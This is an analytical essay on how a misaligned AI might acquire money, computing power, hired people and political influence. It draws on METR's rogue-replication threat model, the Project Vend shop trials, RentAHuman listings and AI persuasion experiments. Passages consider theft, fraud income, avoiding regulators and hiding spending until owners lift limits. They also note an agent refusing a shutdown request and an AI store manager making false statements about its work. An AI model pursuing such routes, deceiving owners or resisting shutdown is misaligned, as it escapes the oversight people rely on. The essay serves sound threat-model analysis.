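An AI could also do paid work, which doesn't require it to outguess other investors. One commenter on KatjaGrace's 2014 post imagined it running a hundred popular blogs for the advertising income and taking freelance jobs under many names.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures whether AI agents can do such jobs. The agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges then decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the other leading models it listed.

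At that rate, an AI could make a living if it could tell which jobs it had done badly. The index leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as finding clients, agreeing on what they want and dealing with their complaints. An AI would also have to get past identity checks at payment companies and marketplaces.

Market size also limits what an AI could earn from freelance work. Upwork, one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, handled about $4 billion of work in 2024, so even an AI that did all of it would earn less than Medallion did. Prices would also fall, because a client who can use Claude for a few dollars has little reason to pay a stranger several hundred to do the same job with the same model.

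Running a business offers more room to grow but requires more judgement. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers and took requests, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and offered a special price to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

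Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools for tracking costs had nearly eliminated the loss-making weeks, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Claude was still easy to talk into things, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, persuaded it to give away its stock and buy them a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000.

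Many of these customers were trying to fool the shopkeeper for fun, so conditions were harsher than in ordinary trade. But a business with a lot of money would attract people trying to fool it for profit. The models in these shops are also old by the standards of late 2026. The improvement within 2025 suggests that poor tools and a lack of fixed procedures caused much of the problem.

A capable AI might eventually build a large legal company like Google, as another of the 2014 commenters suggested. Google took 15 years to reach $60 billion in yearly revenue. OpenAI has grown faster, passing $10 billion a year within three years of launching ChatGPT, but its product is AI itself. A misaligned AI selling the same product would compete with its own developer, which has the data centres.

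### Stolen money and other people's money

Theft could supply the starting money that trading and freelance work would take years to produce. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single day, more than twice the amount stolen in the Ronin hack. The Medallion fund's strategy would take about three months to earn that much.

Keeping the money is harder. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within a week. Two months after the theft, the exchange's chief executive said that about 4 per cent of the money was frozen, and that investigators could still trace 69 per cent but had lost track of 28 per cent. Thieves can also lose the money years later. In 2022, American authorities recovered about four-fifths of the bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. An AI that stole on this scale might well end up with several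 hundred million dollars it could spend, and with police in several countries looking for the culprit.

An AI that could influence rich people would avoid most of these problems, because they already have money and can spend it legally. Karnofsky imagines AIs giving human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and asking them to rent servers in return. The allies need not know what they are helping. A company whose AI makes good investments will probably buy more computing power for it without being asked. The AI then gets some of what it could have bought with its own money, though the company still decides what to buy and can stop. No experiment has measured how much an AI could influence a billionaire or a board of directors, which depends more on persuasion than on finance.

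### Being noticed, and waiting

Markets keep detailed records. The Tokyo exchange stores every order with a code for the account behind it, which is why researchers could study the square-root rule so closely. Exchanges and regulators search records like these for signs of manipulation. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company must disclose the stake.

None of this stops a trader who follows the rules, but unusual success attracts attention. Zuckerman says in Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* that officials from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, spent two years in Renaissance's offices after the Madoff fraud. He has seen no evidence that they found anything wrong. A rogue AI with the same returns would have much more trouble handling such a visit.

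Returns also take time, which faster computers cannot shorten. Nor can an AI easily tell whether its own strategy works, since it faces the same problem as the people running the trading contests. It could address this by making many small bets. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly said that Medallion was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. If the trades are independent, it takes about 18,000 of them to distinguish that rate from chance, and a fund that makes millions of trades can reach that number quickly.

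Strategies that trade quickly can usually absorb the least money, because the price moves they predict are small and their own trades soon shift prices enough to use up the gain. Slower strategies can absorb more money but grow more slowly. Renaissance holds shares for much longer in its funds for outside investors than in its Medallion fund, and it designed the main outside fund to beat the American market by 4 to 6 percentage points a year before fees. If the market returns 10 per cent a year, money in a fund that meets this target doubles about every five years before fees. An AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it within months could not wait that long, though one that was confident of staying undiscovered could.

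## Turning money into computing power, property and hired people

An AI gains power from money only if someone will sell it chips, buildings, machinery or labour. All of these are for sale, but most sellers want to know who the buyer is, and some could not deliver quickly at any price.

### Someone has to sign

People and companies can own buildings, open bank accounts, sign leases and be sued because the law treats both as *legal persons*. AI systems do not have this status. American law has not settled whether an AI is a product, a service or something else, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, discusses whether to give AI legal personality. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025) quotes the commission as saying it is not clear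 that any current system is advanced enough to justify this, though the option will probably attract more interest as AI improves.

A human or a company therefore has to be responsible for whatever an AI buys. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that without such a sponsor, an AI agent cannot use ordinary financial services or make a binding agreement, and that an agent inside a company still depends on human directors. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) likewise concludes that an AI with no owner could not set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee it. Software routinely pays bills from accounts that belong to somebody, and the owner can close the account.

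To make sure this doesn't change, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. An article in AI Frontiers calls such laws premature. It accepts that a rogue AI could use property and contract rights to gain wealth and power, but argues that courts could also punish an AI by taking those rights away. For example, a judge could bar a lawbreaking AI from buying computing power. This might restrain an AI that had assets within a court's reach and expected to keep needing them, but it would do little to restrain one that expected to be beyond the reach of any court soon.

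An AI could also end up without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship. The scenario raises a useful legal question, but the system might run only until a relative reported the death, because banks freeze a customer's account when they learn the customer has died.

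### How well the checks work

Banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Company registries record directors and owners, and since November 2025 Britain has required new directors to prove who they are. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have had lighter duties. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do.

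These checks have a poor record against human criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, and reported the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification.

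These figures are old, and the first two measure how much money the authorities catch, not how much crime the checks prevent. They leave out anyone who gave up on a fraud because a bank asked too many questions. The figures also describe human criminals, who are legal persons with faces and passports. An AI has none of these, so it would fail some checks that a human launderer could pass honestly. Still, governments designed the checks to make crime harder and easier to trace, and it would be optimistic to expect them to stop every attempt by a capable AI. No comparable figures seem to exist for cloud providers, which matter most here.

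### How many copies the money would run

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined how AI agents could use income to get chips and run more copies of themselves. It assumed that the agents had escaped human control and could compete with people at making money. METR found no decisive barrier to their growing until they could do the work of thousands or millions of humans, though this does not mean that such growth is likely.

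METR estimated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for one type of email fraud against businesses. Victims reported about $2.8 billion of such losses to the FBI in 2024, and 5 per cent of that is only $140 million. METR's estimate is therefore right only if worldwide losses, including unreported ones, are well above the FBI's count, which they probably are.

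METR did not think a lack of legal standing would keep the agents from getting chips. It also estimated that graphics cards sold for gaming made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running AI models. That share has probably fallen, because chipmakers' sales have shifted heavily towards data centres. Gaming cards also have little memory, and the leading models need a lot.

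To estimate roughly how many workers the money would support, suppose the agents earn $300 million a year and spend it all on renting chips around the clock. Leading AI chips have mostly rented for a few dollars an hour in recent years, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how many human workers one chip can replace, so the table shows results for several rental prices and several numbers of workers per chip.

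| Rent per chip per hour | One worker per chip | Ten workers per chip | A hundred workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 17,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| $4 | 8,600 | 86,000 | 860,000 |
| $8 | 4,300 | 43,000 | 430,000 |

METR's figure of "thousands" seems a safe estimate. Reaching "millions" would require either cheap chips that each do the work of about a hundred people or a much larger income. A chip can handle many conversations at once, so ten workers per chip is not absurd, but the most capable models are also the largest, and running even one copy may take more than one eight-chip server.

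As in trading, extra copies would soon compete for the same money. If a chip costs $4 an hour and runs ten copies, each copy costs about $3,500 a year. A million copies would cost $3.5 billion, more than all the losses of this type that victims reported to the FBI. To support millions of copies, the AI would need several other sources of income, each with the same limits.

The market for chips is much larger than when METR wrote. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had taken in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. At that rate, $300 million is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of a year's data-centre sales. A rogue AI could spend that much on chips without affecting their price, but it would have only a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that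 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects slower growth ahead. A population of rogue AIs would have had to grow as fast to keep its share of that capacity. If other people's AI systems are about as capable as the rogue ones, that share matters more than the number of rogue copies.

METR decided not to prioritize testing models for these abilities. Having many copies mainly makes a rogue AI harder to shut down, and METR thought shutdown might fail for other reasons, for example if the AI had influence over a powerful country or did its damage very quickly. It preferred to test for the abilities that would make a rogue AI dangerous.

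In a bolder scenario by other forecasters, which builds on *AI 2027*, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and grow to about 100,000 copies by November 2026, most of them working to earn money. Nobody has publicly reported anything like this happening.

### Hiring people

Carlsmith names four ways an AI could get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. A promise of future wealth is worth less if nobody can sue whoever made it. Persuasion could produce more loyal helpers, if it worked. Threats and blackmail give the victim a reason to go to the police. Payment is the simplest, and the only one that people have tried on any scale.

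RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site has more than 787,000 profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a job in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, with no reason given. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", though an artist had placed the order to test the site.

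The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The exact share is unclear. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May and found that 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings in February and found that 99 had arrived through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. All 99 were labelled "human", so the labels YeckehZaare counted are weak evidence of how many listings come from agents.

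Many people wanted the work. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places at a median of $25 each and drew 50,953 applications, but requesters had filled only about 295 places. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. When he applied for jobs, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours because he hesitated. By the end of May, requesters had cancelled more than half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample, and two rival sites had only one listing in total.

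An employer that cannot visit the site also has to find out whether anyone did the work. More than a third of the tasks that YeckehZaare studied required a photograph, and nearly a third required workers to prove their identity. Such proof may be enough for a simple task, such as displaying a sign in a square, but skilled work is hard to check even in person.

An AI that hires people through the site still depends on the financial system. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the article tried to sign up from Iran and was told that the site's tasks were not available there. The lawyer also asks who the employer is. If an AI agent doesn't pay, the worker must figure out whether to sue the agent's developer, the owner of its account or the website.

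### Errands and projects

All of this concerns errands, which take an hour or two, need little skill, and can go to a different person each time. If one worker doesn't turn up, another applicant can do the job. A project such as fitting out a factory needs the same electricians for months, people to supervise them, and permits and insurance in somebody's name. The AI would have to keep track of all of these at once, which current agents have difficulty doing. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to a purchasing agent built by Andon Labs. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

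Illicit work is even harder to staff. Mehta and Deshkumar note that people seeking accomplices have usually had to find them slowly, through personal contacts or criminal forums, but they worry that a website that software can use makes this much easier. They judged about one listing in six to be some kind of abuse. A listing doesn't show that anyone took the job, however, and basic screening could remove most of these. Seven simple rules flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. The site had no such screening when they looked.

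Secrecy also gets harder as more people are involved. Suppose each person who works on an illicit project has a 1 per cent chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that nobody tells is 0.99ⁿ for *n* workers, or about 90 per cent with 10 workers, 37 per cent with 100, and 0.004 per cent with 1,000. Workers who didn't understand what they were helping with would be less likely to tell. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and few of them knew its purpose. But a wartime government ran it and could guard the sites and jail anyone who talked, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

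A large project that looked lawful would avoid much of this problem. Builders put up warehouses for unfamiliar companies without reporting them to the police. The AI would then need a company, a site and a bank willing to deal with it, so a person would again have to sign the paperwork.

### What would hold it back

The scarcest thing changes as the AI grows.

| What the AI wants | What it would probably run short of |
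|---|---|
| A few rented servers | A person or company to answer for the account |
| Thousands of copies | Income, since more copies do not bring in proportionally more |
| Its own data centre | Chips in bulk, a connection to the power grid, construction time |
| Factories | Skilled workers it can rely on, and years to build |

Renting is the quickest way to get computing power, but rented computing power is also the easiest to lose, because the provider can end the contract. An AI that owned its chips would not have this problem, but it would need somewhere to put them. The 8,600 chips in the middle row of the earlier table would draw about 11 megawatts with their servers, roughly what 9,000 American homes use. That is far too much for an ordinary office building but small for a data centre. Epoch AI put the largest data centre in operation at 946 megawatts in September 2026.

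People disagree about how easy it would be to stop an AI from buying computing power. Some think governments would struggle to stop an AI from stealing money but could fairly easily stop it from buying chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them. Others reply that many firms sell or rent eight-chip servers, and that a rule would have to cover all those firms. The difficulty may depend on the size of the purchase. A seller would probably question an order for 100,000 chips, but strict checks on every small rental would burden thousands of honest customers.

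### When a company hands over the budget

An AI working inside a successful company would face almost none of these obstacles if the company let it make spending decisions. The company already has a bank account, a contract for computing power and a staff, and it may have far more to spend than a fraudster could steal.

Andon Labs has gone further than most in letting AI hire people. According to Lichtenberg, when its café needed a barista, the AI in charge advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the offers. At Andon Market, its San Francisco shop, an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna is not legally an employer, so Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. A café that Andon Labs runs in Sweden has passed a labour inspection.

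In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI's own voice, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to refer harder ones to a board. An AI's description of its own work is weak evidence, especially here, because the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records that Luna made false statements about what it had done at the shop. The entry also records that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

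Errors like these are a reason to limit an agent's budget. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that owners will learn they can trust agents only so far and will refuse them unlimited access to bank accounts. It proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which an AI could use property without putting the rest of its owner's property at risk. But the prediction depends on agents continuing to make visible mistakes. If they stopped, owners would begin to see a limit as a waste of money, so a misaligned AI would have good reason to spend carefully and well until they removed it.

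*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines an extreme case in which a founder uses AI agents instead of a small team, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them to run the company without oversight. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an even more extreme case in 1986, in which a company replaces its workers with machines and its managers with computers, then buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Outsiders would hardly notice the change. A law like the one proposed in Missouri would void an AI's appointment as a director but would not stop a human director from signing whatever the AI recommended.

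It isn't clear who would hold the power in such a company. The owners would hold it legally, because they could cut the budget or replace the AI, but in practice they could overrule only the decisions they noticed and understood. A company running 10,000 agents that each make 50 spending decisions a day would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to check every decision, at one minute each. It would instead check a sample, or have another AI do the checking, and would find out about most bad decisions from their results.

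In the journalists' trial, a customer asked the purchasing agent to shut itself down and hand over to a human, and it refused. It also turned down requests for firearms and an order backed by a forged letter. The refusal to shut down does not show that the agent would resist giving up control to Andon Labs, because an agent serving customers should not shut down whenever one of them asks. To test whether it would resist, Andon Labs would have had to give the instruction itself.

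As long as a company can give that instruction and keep operating, its AI has roughly the power of a trusted manager. The AI has more power if nobody on the staff can still do its work, or if rivals would take the company's customers during the weeks needed to replace it. The owners would still have the right to say no to the AI, but doing so might ruin them. How soon a company reaches that point depends mainly on how quickly its owners come to trust the AI, and a profitable year would increase their trust whether or not the AI shared their goals.

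## Influence over public opinion and politics

Owners who let an AI run their company do so because they trust it. An AI that could also win other people's trust might get much of what it wanted by asking.

A misaligned AI would ask different people for different things. 80,000 Hours distinguishes influence over particular people from wider social influence, such as swaying political debate through social media. Devoted followers should be considered separately, because a small group that will act for an AI is useful in a different way from a large group that mildly agrees with it.

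An AI would probably gain the least per person from changing the opinions of a whole population. Voters elect the governments that write the rules, and they can complain when something goes wrong, but they don't decide whether a laboratory retrains a model or a cloud company closes an account. An AI might want the public to support property rights for AI systems, or to lose interest in safety testing. But elections come only every few years, laws often take longer, and a politician who wins with an AI's secret help has no reason to help it in return.

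A few thousand devoted followers could be more useful. They might rent servers in their own names, run a copy of the AI at home or pass on what they heard at work. The AI would not have to pay them, and they would be less likely than hired workers to report it. But most would have no special access to anything.

A misaligned AI could gain more from influencing a few decision-makers than from swaying the wider public. A minister can delay an investigation, a chief executive can sign a contract for computing power, and the head of a safety team can decide that a worrying test result doesn't matter. But the AI would have to persuade the specific people in those jobs, and most of them have colleagues who can overrule them.

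Almost all the careful experiments measure the opinions of the general public, so they provide little evidence about the people whose support would matter most.

### Persuasion in experiments

The largest set of experiments is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They paid 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. On average across the experimental conditions, the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

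Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older of those two versions by training a second model to choose among the small model's possible replies. An AI short of computing power could therefore still be persuasive.

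The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts, but this made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was instructed to argue from information, and 78 per cent otherwise. A model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

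When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying may not be what persuades people. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, a misaligned AI could persuade people without lying, and it would lose little persuasive power by being careless with the truth.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US election, and later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100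 in Poland. In the United States, a conversation moved people's preference by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this with ordinary political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The effects on how people said they would vote were larger in Canada (8 to 10 percentage points) and Poland (6 to 9) than in the United States (2 to 3). These figures compare people who heard the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the other, so they combine the effects of persuasion in both directions. The Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for nine years, so a chatbot had little to add. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had probably thought about much less, the effect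 reached double digits.

People often fear that an AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found some support for this. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given personal details such as its opponent's age, sex, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 per cent of the cases where one of the two was more persuasive. Without this information, it had no clear advantage. The study measured opinions only straight after the debate.

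Larger experiments have found less benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several forms of it, and none added as much as one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. GPT-4 was limited to a sentence or two at each stage of Salvi's debates, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

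Newer models are more persuasive than experts as well as amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive by 4.6 points. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. A separate test measured donations to a real charity against those made after an unrelated conversation. Talking to the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as talking to a canvasser did, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for that charity.

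The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

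| Experiment | People | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | GPT-4 with personal data ahead in 64.4% of unequal pairs | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 6,923 | 12.9 points for AI | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

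### Why the effects shrink outside a study

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and nearly everyone was paid for it. In ordinary life, an AI would first have to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments like these ensure that people receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. Outside an experiment, people may also end the conversation halfway through or hear opposing arguments soon afterwards.

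*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 Americans used the researchers' own chatbot service for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers gave some users a version that quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot for the whole period, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

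Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs and money, and they added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. The chatbot still mentioned it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark to someone asking about a budget is much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument.

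The chatbot's maker could have made it argue harder or more often, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A misaligned AI inside a popular chatbot would face the same trade-off between persuading users and avoiding notice. Its answers would also leave evidence that outsiders could find by asking it the same questions repeatedly over time.

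Velez and colleagues tested one issue with one set of instructions, and their participants knew they were in a study that might involve persuasion. A more capable AI might find better opportunities to persuade people, but it would still have to wait for someone to raise a suitable subject, and people rarely raise politics. In the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

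### The arithmetic of scale

We can make a rough estimate of how far a campaign would move public opinion by multiplying three numbers:

shift = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

If an AI reaches 10 per cent of the population and moves each person it reaches by 5 points, and 40 per cent of that effect lasts, the average lasting shift across the population is 0.1 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

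| Campaign | Reached | Effect | Lasts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 5 points | 40% | 0.2 points |
| Long conversations, measured months later | 10% | 12.9 points | 15% | 0.2 points |
| The same, with fewer people willing to talk | 1% | 12.9 points | 15% | 0.02 points |
| Quiet remarks in a chatbot that half the country uses | 50% | 1 point | 40% | 0.2 points |

The effects in the middle two rows come from the contest with experts, and the effect in the last row comes from the field experiment. Apart from the 15 per cent, the other figures are assumptions. Some effects are in points on an agreement scale and others are in percentage points of support, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the last row is a reason not to dismiss the field experiment's tiny result. A company with hundreds of millions of users, or a misaligned AI inside its product, could have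 as much effect with a barely effective nudge as a campaign could by holding long conversations with a tenth of the country.

A shift of 0.2 points would usually not change who wins an election. If 0.2 per cent of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 0.4 points. That would have been far more than enough to change the result of the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to 537 votes in Florida. In 2016 it would have flipped Michigan but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and in 2020 Georgia and Arizona but not Wisconsin, so it would not have changed who became president in either year. An AI would also have to know in advance which election would be close, and have a good reason to prefer one candidate.

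Cost would not be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 through ordinary campaigning. About 150 million people vote in an American presidential election, so persuading 0.2 per cent of them would cost $14 million to $22 million. But the same researchers found ordinary methods much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy a television slot more easily than it can find 300,000 people willing to be persuaded by a chatbot.

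Rivals can use the same tools. If two campaigns reach equal numbers of people with equally good models, much of their effect will cancel out. As with trading, an AI would gain most while it could do something others could not.

### What real campaigns have achieved

States already use AI for propaganda. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned by October. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but few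 people seem to have noticed them.

In both campaigns, the material that reached an audience had borrowed credibility from a research centre or a news outlet. The comments, which are the easiest material to produce with AI, had the least effect. That fits the field experiment, since text is of little use without readers. The two campaigns are also a biased sample, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and a careful operator could run an open model that no company monitors. Official denials show that a story spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

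American politicians spent heavily on AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026) reports that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that they spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of 220 videos collected by the Wesleyan Media Project did not disclose their use of AI.

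Groups on the Republican side paid for about 90 per cent of these ads, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The ads may still have helped, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and might have lost more without them. Although AI had made the videos cheap to produce, the campaigns still paid $187 million to show them to people.

An AI might try to avoid that expense by posing as many people. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, warns that thousands of coordinated AI personas could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. The warning is mostly a forecast. The nearest thing to a test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written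 comments there under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The researchers' unpublished draft reported that the AI changed minds at three to six times the human rate.

Users of that forum have come to reconsider their views, so the result is weak evidence about people who haven't. The AI also relied on individual arguments instead of pretending to be a majority. But the experiment ran for months before the forum's users learned of it, and it cost very little. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, though evidently not all.

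### People who become attached

The best evidence so far on devoted followers comes from people who grew fond of a chatbot without anyone planning it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and kept to that decision despite protests and petitions.

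The first protest shows that a small number of attached users can get a company to reverse a decision to withdraw a model. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to bring the model back and could do so easily. A company that believed its model was dangerous would have had much stronger reasons to refuse. The protesters also did what unhappy customers usually do, such as complaining online and threatening to cancel. GPT-4o is not known to have organised any of this, so we can't tell how much further they would have gone if it had asked them to.

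OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected cases of users who posted manifestos on behalf of a chatbot persona, sometimes calling for AI rights, often after long conversations with GPT-4o. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common this is, and some of the users may have been ill or joking.

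One person who is emotionally attached to an AI and has a relevant job could matter more than a million attached people without such a job. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to test the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He published his conversations with it, said he had introduced it to a lawyer, and lost his job. Lemoine acted openly and achieved little for LaMDA, but he was willing to sacrifice his career over a model that was weak by today's standards.

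Getting people to act seems to be a different problem from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. In the larger experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign. Those moved to act were mainly people who already supported the cause.

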